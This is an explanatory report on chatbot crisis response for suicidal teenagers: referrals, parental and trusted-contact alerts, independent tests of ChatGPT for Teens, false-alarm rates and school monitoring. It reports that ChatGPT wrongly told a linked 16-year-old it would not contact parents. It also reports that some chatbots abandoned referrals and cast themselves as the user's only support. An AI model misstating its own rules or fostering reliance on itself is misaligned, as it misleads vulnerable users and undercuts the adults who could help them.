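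When the app checked back later, usually within half a day, 48.9% of the intervention group said they had used a crisis service, compared with 39.8% of the control group. But only 41% of participants answered. If none of the others used a service, the rates were 20.5% and 16.1%, or about one extra user for every 23 people in the intervention group. That is a modest but useful effect for a few automated messages. The main reasons for caution are that participants reported their own behaviour and that Morris co-founded Koko.

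Many people who first said they were not likely to use a crisis service later reported using one (43.3%, compared with 69.0% of those who had said "very likely").

The Dutch helpline then tried a similar approach with 1,222 people aged 16 or over who had severe suicidal thoughts and little intention of making contact. Everyone chose their main reason for not wanting to talk to a counsellor. Half then received advice tailored to that reason, with quotes from counsellors and from someone who had sought help, and half received general advice. Of those who finished, 33.1% with tailored advice and 35.7% with general advice clicked the link to the helpline, a difference that chance could easily explain. But the tailored group rated themselves slightly more likely to make contact later.

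Both groups clicked far more often than the usual rate of under 10%, even though the trial had excluded the people most likely to call. The rates would be about 20% and 24% even if none of the dropouts clicked. Asking people why they are reluctant and then showing them a button may therefore matter more than how well the advice fits. The comparison with the usual rate is weak, though, because people who volunteer for a study may be more cooperative than other visitors.

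#### A message to a trusted adult

A chatbot is well suited to helping a teenager write to a parent, relative or teacher. Many people find it hard to put suicidal thoughts into words, and if the chatbot drafts a two-sentence message, the teenager only has to decide whether to send it. The Jed Foundation asks for one-tap cards that a young person can use to reach a parent or counsellor. It also asks companies to help a teenager whose home is unsafe to tell a different adult.

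None of these studies tested whether teenagers send such drafts or what happens if they do. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), which surveyed 53 adults who had used AI in a mental health crisis and interviewed 16 experts, gives some reason to think preparation matters. It interpreted the accounts using a model in which people first consider a change, then prepare for it and then act. A person has to be ready to act to use a crisis line number, while a draft can help someone who is still preparing. But the survey included no one under 18, and people who had a bad experience with AI may have been less willing to describe it.

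#### A direct handoff

In a direct handoff, the chatbot would ask the teenager's permission, open a conversation with a crisis counsellor and stay until the counsellor answers. The teenager would not have to leave the chat, find a number or start a phone call. The company could also see whether anyone answered, and therefore whether the third step succeeded. A handoff would suit people who "just want to chat", because they could keep chatting, but with a person. The Jed Foundation asks for this kind of connection to services such as Crisis Text Line or 988.

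The case for a handoff to a counsellor rests mostly on reasoning. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* cites evidence that hotlines reduce immediate risk for people who call, but adds that few people use a hotline when it is presented without context. A handoff might get more people to a counsellor, but none of these studies compared it with giving a phone number. In the closest human example, SEYLE's emergency procedure, most pupils still did not attend the appointment they were offered. A text handoff would ask less of them, since it might take only a minute.

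A failed handoff could also be worse than just giving a phone number. A teenager who finally agrees to talk to someone and then waits 40 minutes in a queue may not agree again. The chatbot would need to stay in the conversation, be honest about the wait and have another option ready, such as calling a relative.

### Automated support: two precedents

Text4Strength tried to strengthen teenagers' connections with adults through automated text messages. *Text Messaging to Extend School-Based Suicide Prevention* (Pisani, Wyman and colleagues, 2024) tested it with 223 students at a high school in upstate New York that was already running Sources of Strength. Half the students, chosen at random, received 36 short, personalised text sequences over about nine weeks, with games, advice from other students and exercises on handling emotions. They could reply with keywords or short answers. The control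 group received about one informational text a week.

The messages had no significant effect on any outcome just after they ended or three months later. The effect on acceptance of help-seeking was 0.00, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.28 to 0.28, and the result for trusted adults was similar. The trial was large enough to rule out a moderate effect on almost every outcome, but not a small one.

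About 84% of the students replied to at least one text, and the average student replied to nearly nine. But students who replied more did not find the texts more useful, which suggests that companies may be wrong to judge a chatbot by how much teenagers use it. The researchers had also hoped to reach isolated students, but those with fewer friends neither replied more nor benefited more than others.

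This is weak evidence against modern chatbots. The 2016–17 system relied mostly on keywords and could not hold a conversation. The students were mostly well, so they had little room to improve, and the texts had to help beyond a school program they already had. The trial tested general prevention, not how to respond when a teenager discloses suicidal thoughts.

The pilot of crisis response planning is closer to that situation. In a single session, a young person works out their own warning signs, ways to cope, reasons for living and people to contact. *Feasibility Trial of a Single Session of Crisis Response Planning for Youth* (Gorka, Fuller and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 51 adolescents aged 14 to 18 with recent suicidal thoughts to do this by chat, to do it in person, or to fill in a safety plan online by themselves.

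Two weeks later, about 40% of participants no longer reported suicidal thoughts in the past week, with no difference between the groups. Scores on a scale of suicidal thinking fell in the chat and online worksheet groups but not in the in-person group. Ohio State University Wexner Medical Center (2026) reports that the chat group was also more likely than the in-person group to use the plan afterwards.

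With about 17 people in each group, these differences could easily be due to chance. All three groups received some help, so the trial can't show how many would have improved without help. It supports the more limited conclusion that suicidal teenagers will make a plan by text and find doing so acceptable.

The trial does not show that software can do the therapist's job, because a trained therapist was typing at the other end of the chat, according to its registry entry, Ohio State University's *Feasibility Trial of a Single Session of Crisis Response Planning for Youth*. Even the young people who got the worksheet had a risk interview with a therapist first. Participants under 18 also needed a parent's permission, so the trial left out teenagers who were hiding their thoughts from their parents. A trial record on Syfrah describes an automated program that guides people through safety planning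 by text for four weeks, but it gives no results.

### When the young person refuses

Some teenagers will turn down the first suggestion of help. Nepal and colleagues tested how chatbots respond by having a simulated user decline every referral, up to ten times, and then change the subject. Eight of the 17 chatbots stopped suggesting outside help after a single refusal at least half the time. On average, Claude Opus 5.5 kept suggesting it through 0.01 refusals and Gemini 3.7 Flash through 9.94. In all five pairs of older and newer versions, including OpenAI's, the newer version stopped sooner.

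The most persistent chatbots mostly repeated the referral. After the change of subject, Gemini 3.7 Flash asked about the user's safety in only 0.7% of its replies. The four Claude models asked about safety in nearly every reply after a refusal but rarely recommended anyone else. Neither extreme resembles good persuasion. Chatbots that stopped recommending help sooner were also more likely to present themselves as the user's support, whereas a gatekeeper is supposed to connect the person to someone else.

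Of 8,818 replies that urged the user to seek help, only 2% included a question about what was stopping the user. Koko's users had clear reasons for not seeking help, and some of their concerns were based on mistaken beliefs that a chatbot could correct.

The test has limits. The simulated user had no age or history and never softened or gave a detailed reason, which may have made persuasion harder. The researchers also tested the models without the consumer apps' instructions and extra safeguards. They do not claim to know how persistent a chatbot should be.

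### Does a hotline message feel like dismissal?

A suicidal teenager who tells a chatbot something they have told nobody else may take a standard hotline message as a sign that the chatbot wants to end the conversation. Ni and Yang (2025) argue in *Even GPT Can Reject Me* that an abrupt, scripted referral can feel like rejection, add to the person's shame and discourage them from seeking help again. If so, the message could stop the teenager from confiding in the chatbot, which had created a chance to help them.

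They offer this as a hypothesis, based on theories of attachment and therapy and on a few users' accounts. They give no data on how often it happens or whether it leads to harm. The hypothesis applies best to services that cut off the conversation or keep repeating the same message. All but the three most persistent chatbots that Nepal and colleagues tested offered to keep talking in at least 82% of their replies after a refusal.

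The two trials of tailored advice provide some evidence that raising the referral again need not put people off. Koko's users rated the app about equally well whether or not it had asked about their reluctance, and the Dutch participants who received tailored advice were slightly more satisfied than those who received the general text. However, many participants dropped out of both trials, possibly including those who felt most dismissed.

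Ni and Yang instead propose a gradual transition in which the chatbot acknowledges the person's distress, explains its limits and lets them choose between options, such as planning a call or drafting a message. This is mostly sensible, but their version has about ten stages and explains the safety rules before offering any options, which is too slow for someone in immediate danger. It also ends by inviting the person to return to the chatbot, which could encourage them to rely on it.

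A chatbot can informally persuade a young person to accept help and refer them to it in the same conversation. For example, a 16-year-old might say she won't contact 988 because they would send the police. The chatbot could acknowledge her worry, explain that contacting 988 rarely leads to an emergency visit without promising that it never will, and ask whether texting would feel easier than calling. Repeating the number would not address her fear, and dropping the subject would leave her with only the chatbot.

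If she still refuses, the chatbot could ask which adult she would find easiest to tell and help her write the message. Similarly, the gatekeeper in the Dutch course let a student choose a doctor over her parents. But if the girl may attempt suicide tonight, she needs someone with her now, and a chatbot that can only talk to her needs her to agree to tell that person.

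## Alerting a parent, a trusted contact or emergency services

When a chatbot company alerts a parent, a trusted contact or emergency services, the teenager can't stop it at that moment. She can, however, ignore a crisis line the chatbot suggests or choose not to send a message it drafts. An alert could therefore help a 16-year-old who may attempt suicide tonight and refuses to tell another person. But it overrides her wishes, and she may have confided in the chatbot only because she thought what she wrote would stay private.

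A teacher who phones a parent faces the same conflict, but usually knows something about the family and can stay with the student until the parent arrives. A chatbot company can only send a short message to an adult it has never met.

### How an alert from ChatGPT reaches a parent

In September 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) announced ChatGPT's first parental alerts, which covered possible self-harm, including suicide. OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) added alerts for when the company closes a linked teenager's account over violent threats or acts. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) promised parental alerts about eating disorders among its new safeguards for users aged 13 to 17.

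OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, a help page, describes most of the process. For a parent to hear about a suicidal conversation, five things have to happen in order:

1. ChatGPT treats the account as a teenager's, because the user gave an age from 13 to 17 or because software estimated that they are under 18.
2. The parent and the teenager link their accounts. Either can send the invitation, and the other has to accept it.
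3. Software flags the conversation as a possible danger.
4. Trained reviewers look at the case and decide whether the concern is serious.
5. OpenAI sends the parent an email, a text message or a notification on their phone.

The alert briefly describes the type of concern and may suggest sources of support. It contains no part of the conversation, and OpenAI's support staff will not give parents a transcript, even if they ask. The help page advises parents to ask about the teenager's immediate safety, listen without judgement and help the teenager contact a professional or someone they trust.

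The teenager has some control over this process. They agree to the link, perhaps months before any crisis, and can end it whenever they like. If they end it, OpenAI tells the parent, but the alerts stop.

Linking a parent's account to the teenager's is probably the step where most families drop out. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) mentions "encouraging engagement from families" with the company's parental controls but gives no number. Torney and Radesky, in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, note that parental controls on social media have not helped most families, because people do not understand or adopt them. Consumer Reports points out that teenagers can also avoid the controls by opening a second account or using ChatGPT without logging in.

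A hypothetical example shows why linking teenagers' accounts to a parent matters. Suppose ChatGPT correctly treats 80% of suicidal teenagers as teenagers, 20% of those have a linked parent, software and reviewers together catch 60% of the dangerous conversations, and 90% of parents read the alert in time. Then about 9 in every 100 suicidal teenagers would have a parent who read an alert in time. Catching every dangerous conversation would raise this to only 14, while linking every recognised teenager to a parent would raise it to 43.

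### When ChatGPT does not know that the user is 13

The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) is the most detailed independent test of these features. The institute belongs to Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that reviews technology for families. Its testers sent more than 4,000 prompts. They sent about half between 13 July and 17 August 2026, before ChatGPT for Teens launched, and the rest between 25 August and 28 September.

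Part of the test concerned age. OpenAI's software estimates a user's age from signals such as their stated age, how long they have had the account, what time of day they use it and what topics they discuss. In 2025, while still building this system, OpenAI said it would apply the teenage settings whenever it was unsure of a user's age.

The testers registered several accounts with an age of 19, then wrote like younger teenagers, about starting puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. They sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats over seven days and repeatedly said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged this but never switched the accounts to the teenage version.

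The software may need more than a week of ordinary use to identify a young user, and adults imitating teenagers may not produce all the signals it relies on. But a user who says they are 13 has given it the most useful signal. At the very least, a child who enters a false birth year can use the adult version for a week.

The opposite error, mistaking a teenager for an adult, would also end the alerts. If ChatGPT classifies a linked teenager as 18 or older, it removes the link and notifies both the parent and the teenager. The parent of a 15-year-old would at least learn of the mistake, and the teenager could then accept a new invitation.

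### No alerts on newly linked accounts

To find out what triggers an alert, the testers created more than a dozen free accounts and linked each to a parent's account before chatting. They posed as four invented teenagers: a suicidal 14-year-old, a 13-year-old who self-harmed, and a 16-year-old and a 17-year-old with eating disorders. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and the danger was explicit within the first few exchanges.

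None of these accounts triggered an alert. In one conversation on a 16-year-old's linked account, ChatGPT told the user that it would not contact their parents, although alerts were turned on.

For comparison, the Youth AI Safety Institute cites its own tests of AI mental health apps made for teenagers, in which similar disclosures led to a phone call to a parent within 15 minutes. The institute accepts that a much larger, global product may reasonably work differently.

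OpenAI disputes the result. Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes a spokesperson as saying that most of the testing may have finished before the parental controls were fully active, since activation can take hours. OpenAI told the institute that accounts need to be linked for about three hours before a parent can receive alerts. The testers found that some of their accounts had been linked for less than three hours, but they stood by their conclusion because the accounts linked for longer had not produced alerts either.

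The testers have the stronger argument, but OpenAI's reply does weaken their evidence, because the institute does not report how many accounts had passed the three-hour mark. If only six had, a system that alerted parents in 39% of such conversations would still have about a one in twenty chance of sending no alerts. The test therefore makes it very unlikely that alerts work nearly every time, but it can't show that they never work on new accounts.

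The delay is also a problem because a parent who is worried tonight may link the accounts tonight and have no protection during the hours that matter most. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that it needs time to check the parent's identity to avoid linking a teenager to the wrong adult. That is a good reason for a delay, but the parent should be able to see when it ends. According to the testers, OpenAI added the waiting period to a help page only after reviewing their draft. The current page warns that alerts may take up to a few hours to start after the accounts are linked, so a parent could see a successful link and wrongly assume that the alerts were already on.

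### Why news reports give different numbers of alerts

Some accounts of the test report zero alerts, while others report two or four. All three numbers are correct because they refer to different parts of the test.

| Part of the test | Accounts | Prompts | Alerts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main set of prompts, before the launch | One linked 13-year-old | 990 | 2, arriving three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure |
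| Main set of prompts, after the launch | Another linked 13-year-old | 450 | 2, each within an hour of testing on the topic |
| Search for the trigger | More than a dozen newly linked accounts | Conversations of up to an hour | 0 |

Tech Times UK took its headline from the middle row. Writing on behalf of the institute, Fowler (2026) counts all four in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe*.

The figure of two alerts in 450 prompts understates how well the system worked. Child psychiatrists had judged in advance that 251 of the prompts warranted a crisis resource, but those included prompts about conditions such as psychosis and substance use, for which OpenAI does not promise alerts. A parent also doesn't need a separate alert for every message. It matters more whether each crisis produces one, and suicide and disordered eating each triggered an alert quickly. But ChatGPT sent no further alerts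 as conversations on the same topics continued. Neither alert gave the time of the conversation that triggered it, so a parent couldn't tell whether the danger arose ten minutes ago or the previous evening.

The institute concludes that alerts depend more on weeks of sensitive conversations than on how serious a single disclosure is. This would be a major flaw, because a teenager who had used ChatGPT only for homework could disclose a crisis for the first time without triggering an alert. But the institute's own dates fit this explanation poorly. The suicide alert came on 28 August, three days after the second round of testing began, so that account can't have built up weeks of history unless the testers had used it before. The alert about disordered eating came on 11 September, the day after OpenAI switched on that type of alert.

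The accounts that produced alerts were also paid and had presumably been linked for days or weeks, while the new accounts were free and in some cases had been linked for less than three hours. A long history may well make an alert more likely, but a better test would run the same conversation on old and new accounts of the same type, all linked for at least a day.

Alerts seem to have become faster. When Common Sense Media tested them in November 2025, they took from 24 hours to more than 48 and sometimes never came, according to Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*. Both alerts after the August 2026 launch met OpenAI's one-hour target, but two alerts are too few to show that OpenAI usually meets it.

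### What ChatGPT told the teenager instead

If no alert goes out, the teenager depends on the chatbot's own recommendations. The testers ran the same 390 mental health prompts before and after the launch, on linked accounts registered to 13-year-olds. The psychiatrists had judged that 201 of these prompts warranted a crisis resource.

| Share of responses to these 201 prompts | Before launch | After launch |
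| --- | --- | --- |
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Pointed to a general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Did at least one of the above | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the teenager to involve a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Used urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |
| Contained a question | nearly all | 13% |

The average for hotlines does not show the large differences between topics. For suicide and self-harm, ChatGPT named a hotline in 88% of responses before the launch and 77% after. The share fell from 63% to 3% for depression and rose from 4% to 58% for substance use. ChatGPT named no hotline for eating disorders in either period.

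Some of these changes matter less than they seem. The fall from 77% to 74% is only about six prompts. The rise in responses that mention a trusted adult may partly make up for the drop in hotline mentions, since people in crisis turn to family and friends more often than to 988. The clinicians who reviewed the responses also found much of the advice sound, and ChatGPT generally did not help with self-harm. But a suicidal teenager who has no adult to tell needs another option, and ChatGPT left out the hotline in nearly a quarter of its responses on suicide and self-harm.

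The drop in questions is more serious for a gatekeeper. Before the launch, ChatGPT often asked about the teenager's current condition, which is how a gatekeeper finds out whether the danger is immediate. Afterwards it mostly gave advice without asking, although it often invited the teenager to keep chatting. OpenAI's published scores for under-18s would not show this change.

The new teenage settings may not have caused these changes. ChatGPT also adopted its GPT-5.6 models in August, and the Youth AI Safety Institute acknowledges that its test can't separate the two effects. The institute also did not measure how well its scorers agreed with each other. In its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026), it discloses that it receives money from industry, including from makers of some of the products it evaluates, but says that it keeps full editorial control.

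### Adults can choose whom OpenAI tells

Since May 2026, ChatGPT has offered adults a similar feature that gives the user more control. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that a user can nominate one adult, such as a friend or relative, who has a week to accept. If software detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT first tells the user that it may notify this person. It also encourages the user to contact them directly and suggests ways to begin. Trained reviewers then assess the case, which OpenAI aims to do in under an hour. Any message to the contact is brief and, as with parental alerts, includes no part of the chat.

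The help page on parental controls describes no such warning for teenagers. A teenager can also link to only one parent or guardian at a time, while an adult can choose anyone they trust. Parents are responsible for minors and can arrange care, which are reasons to treat minors differently, but a 17-year-old would get more say over who hears about a crisis just by turning 18.

The institute's test shows why it matters which adult is alerted. The invented 14-year-old had lost her mother and lived with an abusive father. The testers counted the missing alert as a failure, but it would most obviously have gone to her father, and she told ChatGPT that contacting him would put her in danger. An alert about a girl in her position needs to go to an aunt, a school counsellor or a crisis service.

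Other companies have mostly chosen different measures. The crisis information in Gemini and Claude leaves the user to decide whether to contact anyone. Character.AI, whose users chat with fictional characters, introduced weekly emails in 2025 that told parents how long their teenager had used the service and with which characters. Later that year it stopped offering open-ended chats to under-18s. Meta announced in October 2025 that parents would be able to see the topics their teenagers discuss with its AI characters. These summaries can help a parent start a conversation, but they don't replace an urgent alert. Meta may have to go further, because a New Mexico court ordered it in August 2026 to overhaul its protections for teenagers, including those involving chatbots, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*.

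### Calling emergency services

When OpenAI launched parental alerts, it said it was still working out when to call emergency services, for example if it detected an imminent threat to life and could not reach a parent. On its current help page, OpenAI tells parents to call emergency services themselves and warns that alerts are not real-time monitoring.

Facebook provides the main precedent. In 2017 it began using software to search posts and live videos for signs of suicide risk. Human reviewers assessed what the software found and could send the person information about support or, in urgent cases, ask local emergency services to check on them. Facebook left out the European Union, where privacy law is stricter. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in November 2018 that the company had helped first responders reach about 3,500 people worldwide over the previous year.

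That number shows that a technology company can organise such calls on a large scale, but not how many of these people were about to attempt suicide, how many would have received help from friends who saw the post, or how they fared after a police officer or paramedic arrived. Without a comparison group, we could not tell whether the program prevented deaths, even with a complete count of visits.

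A chatbot company would have a harder task than Facebook, whose users often give their real names and home towns and have friends who can report a worrying post. Chatbot conversations are private, and the company may have only an email address and a rough location for the user. Fear of the police can also keep people from seeking help, as it did in the Koko trial. Calling emergency services should therefore be a last resort, for when the danger is immediate and nobody closer can reach the teenager in time.

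### What a teenager can expect a listener to keep private

Therapists usually explain at the first meeting that they will keep most of what a young patient says private but may tell others if the patient's life is in serious danger. The details of these limits, and parents' rights to information about a minor's treatment, vary between countries and US states. Teachers can promise much less confidentiality because schools generally expect them to pass a concern about suicide to a counsellor or administrator. In some places, such as Guangdong, the school must also inform the guardians.

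Axios' *How OpenAI's new ChatGPT parental controls work* (2025) points out that the mandatory reporting rules for human therapists did not apply to ChatGPT. A chatbot also has no professional duty of confidentiality, so the company's policies largely determine what stays private. Under OpenAI's policies, a teenager may have more privacy from their parents than from the company. OpenAI withholds the conversation from parents, but its own reviewers may see it, and by default the company can use teenagers' conversations to improve its models.

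A student who talks to a therapist or a teacher can learn the confidentiality rules before disclosing anything. In the test, ChatGPT gave the linked 16-year-old the wrong answer about its rules. Telling teenagers about alerts may discourage them from disclosing, and an ethicist quoted by Northeastern Global News doubts that any teenager would choose a chatbot that might report them. Therapists face the same problem and still explain the exception to confidentiality, because a patient who discovers it only afterwards may not trust the next therapist either.

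### Warning the teenager, choosing the adult and reviewing the case

OpenAI could give teenagers the same warning it gives adults. The chatbot would say that it is worried, that the company may contact the linked adult, and that the teenager can tell that adult first. It could then help the teenager write the message. Some teenagers would tell the adult first, and the parent would then hear about the crisis from their child instead of from a company.

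A warning also has risks, because the teenager might unlink the accounts, claim to have been joking or stop replying. During the test, one user described symptoms of psychosis, then said it had all been a joke and asked ChatGPT to forget them. ChatGPT agreed to remove them from its memory, though it still recommended speaking to an adult. The teenager should not be able to cancel an alert that is already under review, either through the warning or by unlinking the accounts. If the teenager may act within minutes, the company should contact an adult at once and tell the teenager at the same time.

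The best time to choose which adult receives alerts is when the accounts are linked and nobody is in crisis. A teenager could name a second person, such as a grandparent or school counsellor, who agrees in advance to receive them. If the teenager then says that home is unsafe, a reviewer could contact that person instead of the parent. Some parents will object to being bypassed, and a company can't easily verify the teenager's claim. Teachers can't easily verify such claims either, but most would not phone a father whom a student had just accused of abuse.

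Human reviewers can make this kind of judgement, and they can also stop an alert that software triggered by mistake, such as one caused by a song lyric. The main drawback is delay, since even an hour, which is fast for a team that serves users around the world, is too long for a teenager who intends to act now.

Faster review seems affordable for a company of OpenAI's size. Roughly 1.2 million ChatGPT users a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent. If one in 50 of them had a linked parent or trusted contact, there would be 24,000 cases a week to review. At ten minutes each, they would take 4,000 hours, or about 100 full-time reviewers. False alarms could multiply this number several times, and the company would need enough staff at night, but it could still afford a team that reviews the most urgent cases within minutes.

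## What false alarms cost and where to set the threshold

Before a company alerts a parent, software has to flag the conversation, and some of the teenagers it flags will not be suicidal. Even an accurate detector can be wrong about most of the teenagers it flags, because few users are at risk in any given week. The harm from a false alarm depends on what the company does next. A teenager can dismiss an unneeded hotline suggestion in a few seconds, but a police visit that wasn't needed can do lasting harm.

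### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose 1,000,000 teenagers use a chatbot in one week and 0.15% of them, or 1,500, are at risk. The 0.15% is OpenAI's estimate of the share of users of all ages who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week, so the figure for teenagers could differ. If the detector flags 90% of the at-risk users (a sensitivity of 90%), it finds 1,350 of them and misses 150.

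The number of false alarms depends on the detector's specificity, which is the share of users not at risk whom it leaves unflagged. Because 998,500 users are not at risk, even a small error rate produces many false alarms.

| | Specificity 99% | Specificity 99.9% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At risk and flagged | 1,350 | 1,350 |
| At risk and missed | 150 | 150 |
| Not at risk but flagged | 9,985 | about 1,000 |
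| Share of flags that are right | 12% | 57% |

The last row is the positive predictive value. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

To move from the first column to the second, a company needs a better detector or more information. If it only required stronger signs of danger before flagging someone, it would miss more of the teenagers at risk. OpenAI has said that its classifier sometimes underestimated how serious a message was and that it was adjusting the thresholds. Lowering the thresholds on the same classifier would catch more dangerous messages but also raise more false alarms.

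The 12% figure also depends heavily on the assumption that 0.15% of teenagers are at risk. At 99% specificity, about 4% of flags would be right if 0.05% of teenagers were at risk, and 31% if 0.5% were.

False alarms also add up over time. If each week's errors fell on teenagers at random, a 1% weekly error rate would wrongly flag about 41% of them at least once in a year, and a 0.1% rate would flag about 5%. In practice, the errors would probably fall repeatedly on the same teenagers, such as those who write dark fiction or quote sad lyrics.

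### Why predicting an attempt or a death is harder

This detector only has to recognise something already in the conversation. Whether a teenager later attempts suicide also depends on things that have not happened yet, such as an argument or a friend calling at the right moment.

Deaths are also far rarer than suicidal conversations. At the national rate for ages 15 to 19, fewer than two of the million teenagers would die by suicide in a given week. Even a detector that could predict those deaths with 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity would raise about 600 false alarms for every death it correctly predicted.

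Real prediction models are much less accurate than that. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) combined 53 studies of models that predict suicide or hospital-treated self-harm, many of them using health records. Sensitivity ranged from 45% to 82% and specificity from 91% to 95%.

The researchers also calculated likelihood ratios, which measure how much a flag multiplies the odds that a person is at risk. The imaginary detector with 99% specificity has a ratio of 90, while the real models' ratios ranged from 6.5 to 9.9. With a ratio of 10, only 0.1% of flags for suicide in the general population would be correct. Among people who have left hospital after self-harm, the share rises to 17% for suicide and 66% for repeated self-harm, because these outcomes are much more common in that group.

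Models for teenagers can look better than this. *Predictive Performance of Machine Learning for Suicide in Adolescents* reports a pooled score of 0.84 for suicide attempts. This means that 84% of the time, the model gives a randomly chosen teenager who attempted suicide a higher risk score than a randomly chosen one who did not. But you can't work out from the pooled score alone what share of flagged teenagers would attempt suicide, because that also depends on how common attempts are.

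Spittal and colleagues conclude that these models are not accurate enough for screening or for deciding who gets treatment. Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024) disagree in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, arguing that a low positive predictive value may not be a problem if being flagged does no harm and the help that follows has other benefits. Fazel has a stake in the question because he helped develop one of these models, but the argument is sound.

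*Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients*, by Ross, Zuromski and colleagues, calculates how often a flag for suicide risk among US adults must be right to be worth its cost. For a safety plan with follow-up phone calls, only 0.8% of flagged patients need to be people who would attempt suicide, so 124 of every 125 flags could be wrong. For cognitive behavioural therapy, which costs about 11 times as much, the figure is 1.7%. The model includes the money and patient time spent on a false alarm but not distress, lost trust or a police visit, so its low thresholds apply only to gentle forms of help.

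### A rule for deciding when to act

The same reasoning gives a general rule. Let *p* be the probability that a teenager is at risk. If she is, acting brings a benefit *B* compared with doing nothing. If she isn't, acting does a harm *H*. On average, acting is worthwhile when the expected benefit is greater than the expected harm:

*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *H*

Moving the terms that contain *p* to one side gives *p* × (*H* + *B*) > *H*, and therefore:

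*p* > *H* / (*H* + *B*)

The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer introduced this rule to medicine in 1975. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) illustrates it with surgery for suspected ovarian cancer. If an unnecessary operation has a harm of 5 and treating a real cancer has a benefit of 80, the threshold is 5/(5 + 80), or about 6%, which means accepting up to 16 unnecessary operations for each cancer found.

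Nobody has measured *H* and *B* for a chatbot's actions, so the numbers below are only illustrative. One unit is the harm of an unneeded hotline suggestion.

| Action | Harm if not at risk (*H*) | Benefit if at risk (*B*) | Threshold | False alarms worth accepting per true case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Suggest a hotline | 1 | 100 | 1% | 100 |
| Alert a parent | 50 | 200 | 20% | 4 |
| Send the police | 300 | 300 | 50% | 1 |

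Other plausible numbers would also be unlikely to give all three actions the same threshold. A detector whose flags are right 12% of the time would be accurate enough for suggesting a hotline but not for alerting parents. A single "suicide risk" setting that triggers every response would therefore be a mistake.

The better detector isn't accurate enough to justify sending the police, even though 57% of its flags are correct. A police visit makes sense only if someone may act within hours, and most people who show signs of planning or intent are probably not in that position. If one in ten of them were, only about 6% of the detector's flags would involve someone in immediate danger.

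"At risk" also has to describe the teenager's current state, not a later outcome. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, warn against counting an outcome twice. If "at risk" meant "will attempt suicide", *p* would already include the chance of an attempt, and a company that also used that chance to calculate *B* would count it twice. Defining "at risk" as "is thinking about suicide and may act on it" keeps the chance of an attempt in *B* alone.

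The threshold applies to each teenager, while the 12% is an average over everyone flagged. Some of those teenagers may have a 2% chance of being at risk and others a 90% chance. A company that estimated each teenager's probability could alert only the parents of the second group. It would have to check that its estimates were accurate, meaning that about 20 in every 100 teenagers given a probability of 20% were at risk.

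### What happened when schools scanned pupils' devices

Software that monitors students' school accounts and devices is the closest existing case. Reason's *Does Spying on Laptops Really Prevent High School Suicides?* (2024) cites a New York Times investigation that found that almost half of American students are monitored this way. Products such as Gaggle and Lightspeed Alert search what students write for signs that they may hurt themselves or others, then alert school officials and sometimes the police.

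The best count of false alarms comes from Lawrence, Kansas. Lurye (2025), in *Schools are using AI to spy on students*, reports that Gaggle alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including over 200 from homework. If staff spent half an hour on each non-issue, they used about 400 hours, or ten weeks of one counsellor's time.

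A third of the alerts were therefore useful in some sense, which is better than 12%. But Gaggle also looks for violence and nudity, so some of those alerts may not have involved suicide. Officials say the software has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. Some mistakes were crude. For example, one student said Gaggle flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health".

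In Vancouver, Washington, nearly 2,200 students, about 10% of the school district's enrollment, were the subject of a Gaggle alert in one year, according to *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*. At the district's arts school, the share was about one in four. Some of those students may have needed help, but students who write stories and make art will also produce more material that looks alarming out of context. One student there had to see the principal over a short story with a mildly violent scene.

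#### When an alert leads to the police or a hospital

In Polk County, Florida, the school safety program received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years, which led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations, or about one for every seven alerts. Florida's Baker Act allows the authorities to require a mental health evaluation of someone who may be a danger to themselves or others. Lurye quotes Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, as saying that many children remember such an evaluation as traumatic and damaging. The district has not shown how many of the children hospitalised were in serious danger or how they fared afterwards, so some of the evaluations may have saved a life and others may have been unnecessary.

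Police visits can frighten even a student who is quickly cleared. CIRICS's *Spying on students to prevent suicide* describes three officers who came to a family's home after software flagged a phrase a 17-year-old had typed at school. Her parents woke her so the officers could question her. The phrase came from a poem she had written years earlier. Her mother called the visit one of the worst experiences of her daughter's life.

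A police visit is also riskier for some users than for others. People with experience of suicidal crises told Saltz and Leibowicz that emergency intervention can be especially fraught for minorities who face a higher risk of police violence. As of early 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no AI company that referred self-harm cases to the police, but a company that alerts a parent can't control whether the parent calls the police.

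#### Whether monitoring prevents suicide

Nobody has established that monitoring saves lives, a benefit that might make these harms acceptable. Newsday reports that no independent study has shown a measurable fall in student suicide. RAND researchers write in Time that no one has documented what schools and police do after an alert or what happens to the students. Studies also haven't examined how many at-risk students the software misses.

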